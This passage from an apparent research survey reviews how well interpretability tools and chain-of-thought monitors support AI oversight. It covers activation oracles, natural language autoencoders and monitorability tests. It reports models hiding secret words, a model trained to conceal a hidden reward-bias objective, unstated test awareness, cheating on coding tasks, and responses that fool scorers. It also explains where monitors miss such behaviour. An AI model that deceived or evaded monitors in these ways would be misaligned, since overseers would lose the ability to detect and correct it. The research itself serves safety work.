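Other experiments show that verbalizers sometimes recover information that is in neither the text nor their own training. Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of the shuffled PersonaQA test with 100 people. They trained activation oracles only on the original target model, then applied them to a copy that had learned the biographies. The prompts to the copy contained only the person's name. The oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without oracle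 training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from Anthropic, reached 35%. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared a given answer, so blind guessing would rarely do better than 5%. The oracles evidently recovered some information from the activations, although most of their answers were wrong.

The researchers also used models trained to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but must never say it. When asked for the word directly, the models did not reveal it. The oracle identified the word from their activations 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On two of three tests of secret-keeping, the oracles matched or beat the best methods that use only prompts and the model's replies.

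Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, got much higher rates with five secret words and a different model, Qwen3-8B. Their oracle named the word 93% of the time while the model was giving hints. It could have recovered the text of the hints and inferred the word from that, but it also did well when the model was writing text that gave little away. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a stricter comparison for a related type of verbalizer. The verbalizer named the right secret word at 12% to 25% of positions where models hiding different words were processing identical text, so text inversion can't explain its success.

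Bersia and Gaintseva then trained new oracles on the activations of the secret-keeping models themselves. These oracles found the secret word less often than the original oracle did. On models trained only on the game, the original oracle found the word 94% of the time, oracles trained on a model with a different secret word found it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same word found it 35% of the time.

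A probe could still detect the word inside the oracle, so the information had reached the oracle but was missing from its answer. The oracle probably learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training and never helped to distinguish one example from another. An auditor could run into this problem if the only model available for training an oracle was the suspect one. If the oracle then reported no secret, the auditor couldn't tell from its answer whether the model had one.

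### Identical words with different internal states

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the published oracles on tasks closer to what an overseer would want. In one, the target model worked on puzzles that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers collected 54 fragments of its reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", that didn't reveal which kind of puzzle it was working on. They compared the oracle's answers for identical fragments from the two kinds of puzzle, and in 53 of 54 cases the oracle classified both the same way. It never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the puzzle was complete.

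In another task, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model gave it. It produced the numbers 10 and 12 for every problem, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. The researchers caution that the correct number may still have ranked high among the oracle's candidates, a possibility they did not check thoroughly.

A third task concerned *sycophancy*, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. The target model's reasoning justified the new answer without mentioning the user's preference. Jakkli and colleagues measured how well the oracle detected sycophancy using *AUC*, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen sycophantic case higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The oracle's AUC was 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe reached 0.77, but it was tested on its own training data, which inflates its score.

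The oracles did better on other tasks. When the researchers slightly altered the target model's activations to make it talk like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text. A language model that read only the text did not detect it. The oracles could also sometimes explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 100 of 2,300 explanations were correct and specific, and gave information that another model could not infer from the preceding text. But when the researchers changed the mistake earlier in the reasoning and kept the words the same where the oracle read the activations, every explanation that correctly reflected the new mistake repeated a keyword from just before that point.

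Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles built from Qwen, a Chinese model, about politically sensitive topics that Qwen avoids. An oracle given no activations sometimes revealed more than one that received them, because it already knew the facts and training it as an oracle had loosened Qwen's censorship. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check, which applies the earlier test of usable information to oracles.

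### Better oracles and readable intermediate steps

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some of the poor results come from how researchers score the answers. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle got only half of the yes-or-no questions right because it nearly always answered "no". Yet its AUC was 0.83, because it gave "yes" a higher probability in sycophantic cases than in others. This bias toward "no" can't fully explain the earlier result of 0.60, which was already an AUC.

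They also improved the training. In the new data, a language model reads a passage of the target model's reasoning and writes a question about what comes next. The question should be hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations. With this and other changes, the chance-adjusted score on their benchmark, AObench, rose from 0.24 to 0.44. The new oracles still often invent details.

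An overseer can avoid many of these errors by asking the same question several times. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and kept an answer only if at least eight of them agreed. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of the questions still had an answer. Checking for agreement helps catch random errors but is less useful against a fixed prior, since an oracle that answers 12 to every arithmetic problem is perfectly consistent.

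*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the verbalizer's work between two models to make it easier to inspect. One model rebuilds the source text from an activation without seeing any question, and the other answers questions from that rebuilt text alone. If an answer is wrong, an overseer can check whether the rebuilt text already contained the mistake. But a fact missing from the rebuilt text may still have been in the activation.

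Zhao and colleagues compared how well several methods recovered the gist and details of short texts from one activation of Llama 3.1. Patchscopes scored 0.03, SelfIE 0.12, an activation oracle 0.42 and LatentQA 0.48. Their own method scored 0.61 after training that rewarded reconstructions for supporting correct answers and preserving names and numbers. The same model provided the training rewards and graded the test, so part of this gain may reflect what that model tends to score highly. The test also measures recovery of the input, not the privileged information that Li and colleagues sought.

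Verbalizers may not need to share the target model's design. In Li and colleagues' tests, a LatentQA verbalizer built on Ministral scored no higher than 0.20 on any kind of question about Llama 3's activations. However, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports better results with an *adapter*, a small network that converts one model's activations into a form another can use. Removing one part of the system at a time suggested that the adapter supplied the facts, while training the verbalizer further mainly affected how it handled the task. This is some evidence that the content of the answers came from the activations.

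### Features that change with the random seed

Like verbalizers, sparse autoencoders produce output that depends on more than the target model. They break each activation into a few active features, and their training starts from random numbers generated from a *seed*. If the features they find are the ones the target model uses, a different seed should produce nearly the same features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired up the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if its directions were within about 45 degrees. They found that 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, and 42% for Pythia 160M, with about 32,000. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features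 in each one appeared in none of the others.

A feature can have a convincing explanation without being reproducible. One of the unshared features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted well where the feature would be active. The feature's closest match in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. An overseer who saw only one of these autoencoders would have no sign that the other had learned something different.

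Later results are less discouraging but vary widely. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable across seeds when the autoencoder could use 64 features at a time. This fell to 56% at 128 features and nearly to zero at 256. It also found that statistics from a single training run can predict fairly well which features will be stable, so an overseer could get some warning of unstable features without training the autoencoder many times.

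In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The stable features contributed most to rebuilding activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones more often responded to punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them had little effect.

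The individual unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same *subspace*, or set of directions. The autoencoders had apparently divided this subspace in different ways, so the data seem to determine the subspace but not the individual features. Unstable features were also active less than half as often as stable ones, so a feature for some rare kind of misbehaviour might be hard to reproduce.

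### Many circuits for one small network

Other researchers try to explain a behaviour by finding a *circuit*, a small part of the network that can produce the behaviour by itself. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every possible circuit.

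The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two possible algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the steps of each. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. None of the many other small networks they examined had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. The number of interpretations tended to be higher in larger networks and lower in networks trained to do more tasks at once.

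This ambiguity arose because the criteria for a good explanation were too weak to distinguish between the candidates. The researchers were not missing evidence, as they would be if a log entry were missing, because they had every weight and could run the network on any input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes such cases as failures of identifiability, but calls the term a conceptual analogy until someone states interpretability as a formal problem of statistical inference.

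Similar ambiguity appears in real language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that take two steps to answer, such as naming the villain opposed to the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with the ones they had on a simpler question about the main character. This often changed the model's answer to that of the simpler question, for example from "Scar" to "Simba", while changing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set changed which answer the model preferred, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer.

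Yavuz also shows that a standard control can be too weak. In a test on capital cities, switching off 12 chosen neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while switching off random neurons did almost nothing. This comparison could not show whether the chosen neurons held information about a particular capital. Replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals did almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so there is no evidence that they held anything specific to one city.

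### Whether one explanation is enough

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the model will do or helps people control it. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view of sparse autoencoders, recommending that the features be treated as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that circuits that look different can implement the same mechanism. The study extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task in which the model copies a sequence it has seen before. Circuits extracted using common words looked different from those extracted using rare words, but each kind worked on the other's words. A core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance in all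 but the smallest model. The same method found real differences in small networks that had learned two separate rules, so it can detect at least some differences in mechanism.

Not all alternative explanations are equivalent in this way. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in how researchers extract and test circuits, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Overseers who rely on the pragmatic reply therefore have to test whether it holds in their own case, for example by checking whether the circuits make the same predictions on new inputs.

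The reply also works better for some questions than others. If an autoencoder finds a feature that reliably predicts when a model will produce insecure code, an overseer can use that feature even if another training run would have divided the activations differently. But Paulo and Belrose also mention a more ambitious hope, that a full list of a model's features could help show that the model will never lie. A list can't support that conclusion if another run of the same method finds features missing from it.

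## Experiments on natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), unlike an activation oracle, can be trained without questions about activations whose answers researchers already know. One model describes an activation in words, a second model rebuilds the activation from that description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and used it to audit Claude models before release, as described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Every description comes with a reconstruction score, and several later experiments tested whether a good score means that the description is true.

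### From activation to text and back

The NLA's verbalizer is a copy of the target model. The researchers prompt it to describe an activation, replacing a placeholder token in the prompt with the activation itself. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The *reconstructor* is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It takes the passages as input and outputs a list of numbers as long as the original activation.

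Let h be the activation, z the text and R(z) the reconstruction. Training tries to minimise the average squared error,

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

The fraction of variance explained compares this error with that of always guessing the mean activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.4 and the NLA's error is 0.1, the FVE is 0.75.

The two models are trained together. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring its outputs closer to the original activations. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of description that led to small reconstruction errors. A penalty discourages large changes from its initial way of writing.

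That initial way of writing comes from a *warm start*. Untrained copies of the target model produced nonsense, because they had never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose. The researchers point out that the error they minimise doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

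### Findings that other evidence confirmed

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on five such transcripts, each with a different language. The right language appeared in the NLA's descriptions well before the model switched to it, and other foreign languages almost never appeared. In the Russian case, the first mentions of Russian came before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

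The NLA's output led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong support for the hypothesis because the training data existed independently of the NLA.

They could also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changed. When Claude wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation:

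change = R(edited text) − R(original text).

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit". About half the time, the line ended with "mouse" or "house", as intended.

In a second, less direct editing test, the user asked for an odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and applied the resulting difference to the model's activation, odd answers became more common than they did after a random change. The edit had not added any odd numbers to the text, so it can't have worked just by making the added words more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this evidence that the NLA captured a belief that the model based its choice on. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify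 Without Explaining*, propose the weaker reading that the activation affects the choice but might represent the instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of output, rather than a belief. The effect was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the model's preference for even numbers through Anthropic's public interface.

These edits show that particular words in a description correspond to something that influences the model, but they don't show that the rest of the description is accurate. For example, the couplet's description also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt.

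### Test awareness that a model doesn't state

Overseers can check a model's reasoning text for signs that it recognises a safety test, but the model may recognise one without saying so. To look for unstated awareness in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another model checked the descriptions for references to a test. The researchers counted a transcript as test-aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions contained such a reference.

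By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The researchers also applied the measure to 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, a programming tool. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified (a set of programming problems), 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and under 1% in ordinary use of Claude.ai.

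With two of 50 transcripts flagged, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate just above 5% is therefore hard to distinguish from the Claude Code transcripts, but the result for SWE-bench Verified is clearly different.

Two more checks gave the expected results. When the researchers altered the model's activations to strengthen or weaken its representation of being in a test, the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. When they had Claude rewrite prompts to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

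Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the same direction as the model's suspicion, not that it is calibrated. A rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. The rate depends heavily on how many tokens they sample per transcript. If one description in a thousand mentions a test, independently of the others, sampling 50 tokens flags about 5% of transcripts and sampling 500 flags about 39%.

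The measure can also miss awareness that the model states outright. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. The sample of 50 tokens seems to have missed the short passages where it did so, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to those passages didn't mention a test. Reading every token isn't practical for long transcripts, because the NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation. An overseer who gets no flags therefore can't conclude that the model was unaware of being tested.

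Šekrst and Geld raise a different problem. The same results would appear if the activations represented artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting rather than a belief about being in a test. For instance, one of the more realistic prompts turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from a chemist asking for help, which removed both the exam format and a reason for suspicion. The experiments still show whether something inside the model differs between tests and real use. That is enough for some purposes, since a model could behave differently in response to the formatting alone.

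### An audit for a hidden objective

The auditing experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Its training documents described an invented Oxford paper about 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned about the biases and was exploiting them.

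Auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked the model for something like a recipe, ran the NLA on the response and found descriptions that referred to known reward-model biases. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the auditors found. The choice of layer also mattered, because an NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the model, as in the other experiments, produced descriptions that mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

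The NLA's training data didn't include the invented paper. But the researchers had built the verbalizer from the suspect model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the paper. The verbalizer may have drawn on those weights instead of the activation, much as the LatentQA verbalizer repeated facts from its own training. This hardly matters for this audit, because either source reveals what the suspect model had learned. An auditor would need to distinguish the two sources to show that the concept of reward models was active in the model while it wrote a particular recipe.

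Auditors may not need a new NLA for every version of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested NLAs for four models and found that the NLAs could be reused on lightly finetuned versions without retraining. Reconstruction worsened noticeably only for the largest model. They also report mostly positive results from using NLAs to identify the purpose of the finetuning.

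The advantage may be smaller for behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then gave AI predictors a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Predictors that could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder did no better than those with the transcript alone.

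The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit targeted. But for edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's text explicitly described that part of the prompt as a cause of the behaviour only 0.6% of the time.

### True themes and false details

Claims about the input text are the easiest part of an NLA's output to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a judge model compare such claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA with the text. According to a later replication by other researchers, the text supported 64% of the claims about themes, 28% of those about entities such as people and places, and 24% of those about details such as quotations. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

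A claim was more likely to be true if the NLA also made it at several of the preceding tokens. The reconstructor is less helpful for judging whether a claim is true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but individual results were so noisy that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor a weak check on any single claim. Deleting a false but related claim also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that this is what one would expect if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject, and true claims are just the closest.

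Other NLAs make even more unsupported claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of their claims. Yet a model that read only the NLA's output answered questions about the source's topic, tense and other properties with 79% to 86% accuracy, and picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. A description can be useful even if most of its claims are unsupported. Some of those claims may also be right about the activation. If a description correctly stated what the model planned to write next, the judge would still count that claim as unsupported if it wasn't in the source.

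This pattern resembles a resolution limit because coarse content survives better than fine detail. Some detail seems to disappear before the verbalizer is involved. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes recovered specific facts from individual activations about a third as well as they recovered the gist, although a linear probe can miss facts that the activation contains.

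The comparison with lenses has limits. Nobody has proved a bound of this kind for NLAs, and we can't calculate an SRF because there is no scale for how many times finer an entity is than a theme. Verbalizers also fail to report details that are available. In a synthetic setting where Dingeto knew the true content of every activation, a probe could recover some details 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. A better verbalizer could close that gap. An NLA also writes a specific name or quotation instead of leaving a visible blur as a lens does, so its output is more like the sharp faces that image generators produce from a few pixels.

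All of these error rates are for claims about the input, but overseers mostly want to know about the model's plans and beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't extend their error rates to claims about plans and beliefs, which nobody can check against a text.

### Starting from false descriptions

If training for reconstruction pushed descriptions towards the truth, it should correct a verbalizer that starts out writing falsehoods. Other researchers tested this in 2026 by retraining an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. They changed only the warm start, for which they had Claude write descriptions that were related to each text but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. They then used another Claude model to judge how many of the NLA's claims were *plausible*, meaning true of the source text.

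| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After full training, the two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although 99.3% of the claims made by the NLA with the false start were implausible. Training made that NLA only slightly more accurate and made the normal NLA less accurate.

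Training did remove other oddities. In a separate run, the researchers ended every warm-start description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, and the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. False claims that vary with the text do help, because the reconstructor can learn which activations they go with.

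The experiment was limited to a single small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's setup. In the false descriptions, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and those few words may account for much of the reconstruction. The normal NLA was also far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, which had a lower FVE of 0.61, though a different judge assessed that one. The result still shows that an overseer can't tell from the FVE whether the text is mostly true or almost entirely false, but it doesn't show that a well-made NLA is 99% wrong.

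Evidence is mixed on how ordinary training affects accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims from their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose.

### Why the score doesn't fix the meaning

Suppose an NLA describes texts about dogs as "about dogs" and texts about cats as "about cats". If the verbalizer swapped the two words in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before processing the text, every reconstruction and the FVE would stay the same, but the descriptions would be false.

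The same argument works for any reversible rule π that replaces one text with another. If V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, the new pair first applies π to the text and then undoes it:

R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).

The FVE measures how well the text distinguishes one activation from another, and a consistent code can do that as well as plain English. The score therefore can't establish what the text means, just as a perfect training score couldn't distinguish a reporter that translates from one that simulates a person. The text's link to ordinary English comes from the models' earlier training on language, the warm start, and the penalty for drifting from the warm start. If the warm-start descriptions are false, the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to them.

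Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so their reconstructors don't seem to depend on such codes in the wording. But translation doesn't correct false statements, and these can still help the reconstructor.

Private codes appeared in Dingeto's synthetic setting. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. A separately trained reconstructor relied on that wording much less but still depended on the true claims. Comparing reconstructors could therefore help an overseer detect a private code, but two reconstructors that had learned from the same false summaries might share the same code.

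The score can also fail to reflect a false detail that isn't part of any code. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to test which of two descriptions led to a reconstruction closer to the true activation. The original description did better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It did better than versions of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%), compared with 50% for guessing.

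The geometry explains why one word makes so little difference. The reconstruction is already about 22° away from the true activation. Changing one token moves it by 1.6°, in a direction nearly at right angles to the existing error. For an exact right angle, the new error θ satisfies

cos θ = cos 22° × cos 1.6°,

which gives about 22.06°. A change in one claim therefore adds about 0.06° to the error, compared with nearly 24° for a description of a different activation.

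Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true, which is a serious weakness. Lek and colleagues found that the source did not support 93% of the claims made by the released NLA for this model. Many comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, in which case the 60.2% is weak evidence of how well the reconstructor recognises true ones. Dingeto's audit, which didn't need this assumption, reversed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the method detected only 28% of topics that the activations were known to encode.

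The gap could be even wider for claims about a model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two parts. The first is that an activation responds to words like "sorry", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, replacing the second with a false account of the model's purpose would not change the score.

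### Attempts to fix the training

One response is to reward accuracy directly. In an informal experiment on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, a researcher added a reward for names, numbers and similar details that appeared in the source text. Over 800 training steps, the share of such details that matched the source rose from 12% to 42%, with no loss of FVE. This confirms that a more accurate text can support an equally good reconstruction. But the reward is based only on matching words, and it can't be extended to claims about the model's reasoning, which have no source text to match.

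Lek and colleagues instead changed how they scored reconstructions. Under the usual score, a description can add some true and useful information without increasing the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and a description correctly identifies it as horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the reconstructor's best single prediction is still zero and the reward does not increase.

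Their method, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and rewards the verbalizer if the text helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either the right-pointing or the upward activation, the word "horizontal" is now enough to show which one it was. On three models, the texts were about as useful as those from the usual training, and the share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% on Qwen, from 78% to 61% on Gemma and from 81% to 73% on Apertus. Most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues note that the new reward doesn't require the text to be true either.

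Dingeto's proposal, *RECAP*, changes the target model. During training, small added classifiers push the model to keep chosen facts in a form that a probe can read. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, separately trained probes could then detect the chosen content with an AUC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. A new verbalizer still stated that content correctly less than half the time, but an overseer could use the probe to check the verbalizer's text. When Dingeto edited descriptions to contain lies but kept their reconstruction scores high, the probe detected the lies with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

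RECAP works only for content that developers choose in advance and can label correctly during training. They could label whether a text mentions a particular word, but to label a hidden plan, they would first need some other way to know when the model had one.

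## Experiments on reading reasoning text, answers and summaries

A monitor that reads a target model's chain of thought doesn't need a verbalizer, because the signal is already in words. But many overseers see only the model's actions, only its final answer, or a summary that the developer releases in place of the reasoning. Experimenters can measure what a monitor loses in each case by showing it different parts of the same record.

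### Three kinds of test

To score a monitor, researchers need to know what the target model did. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents 13 evaluations from OpenAI that establish this in three ways.

*Outcome-property* tests use tasks in which the result reveals what the model did. In one, the model has to write a program that meets an impossible time limit. If the program passes its tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should detect this.

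*Process* tests use problems that have only a few known methods of solution. One asks how fast a muon, a short-lived particle, is moving if it travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three ways to reach the correct answer, all of which use special relativity. If the model answers correctly, the monitor has to find one of these methods in the model's output.

*Intervention* tests change the prompt and measure how the model's answers change. For example, if a hint that a Stanford professor favours answer D makes the model choose D more often, the monitor has to judge whether the hint influenced each answer.

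In intervention tests, even the researchers don't know which individual answers the hint caused. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses among four options without the hint, and so picks D 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the professor's hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D 85% of the time. The hint causes 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of the D answers, but someone who knows only the two rates can be sure of just (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or 71%. This is partial identification, so the scoring gives a monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least 71% of the D answers. In this example, a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get full marks.

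The basic score is

TPR × TNR,

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Coin-flipping scores 0.25. The helper that always reported "the agent asked first" was right 90% of the time but would score 0, because it never detects an unauthorised edit. The score also doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates.

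Process tests measure only the true positive rate because they have no clear negative cases. A model that gets a problem wrong may still have used a valid method and made an arithmetic mistake.

### Reasoning compared with actions

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors, usually GPT-5 Thinking, that saw only the target model's reasoning, only its actions and final answer, or everything. Monitors that saw only the reasoning could not see the actions they had to judge, but in almost every setting they did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions and final answer. Monitors that saw everything generally did best.

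Guan and colleagues also found that when they gave a weaker monitor more time to think, its score rose faster if it could read the chain of thought. This fits the data-processing inequality, since a monitor that thinks longer about a signal can extract only the information the signal contains.

Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one on ordinary tasks and be much easier to monitor, but this took more computation. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability, although OpenAI now expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

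Some misbehaviour requires little reasoning. In one group of tests, the model's tools were broken or essential information was missing, and the model could misbehave just by claiming that it had finished the task. The researchers found dishonest claims that the monitor could not detect from the reasoning. Monitorability was also very low in a test of whether models side with the user when judging personal disputes.

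More evidence can make a real monitor worse. While monitoring training runs, Guan and colleagues found a few cases in which the model's final response misled the monitor, apparently with text designed to fool the system that scored the model's answers. An ideal reader would have discounted that text.

The tests do detect some losses of signal. When the researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, its monitorability fell sharply, mostly because the model wrote much less. When they penalised another model for mentioning three specific topics, including cheating on its reward, its score fell slightly on one of the 13 evaluations but not generally. An average over many tests can therefore hide a narrow loss. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have worked better on other OpenAI models.

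### Which tests concern misbehaviour

Researchers who later worked with the published tests argue that only the outcome-property tests show how well a monitor detects harmful actions. In their view, intervention tests measure at best how well a model reports what influenced its answer, and process tests measure how fully it writes out its steps. A model could do both well on ordinary questions and still not mention an act of sabotage.

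Guan and colleagues included tests of harmless behaviour partly because better-aligned models will misbehave too rarely to provide enough cases. The correlations they report between the different kinds of test give this approach some support for current models. OpenAI says it is an open question how well the tests of harmless behaviour predict real failures.

The critics also found practical problems when they ran hint tests on three DeepSeek models with three sets of questions. On average, only 3% to 24% of the questions in each set showed a strong enough effect to use. The usable questions also differed between models, so comparing two models' scores partly meant comparing different questions.

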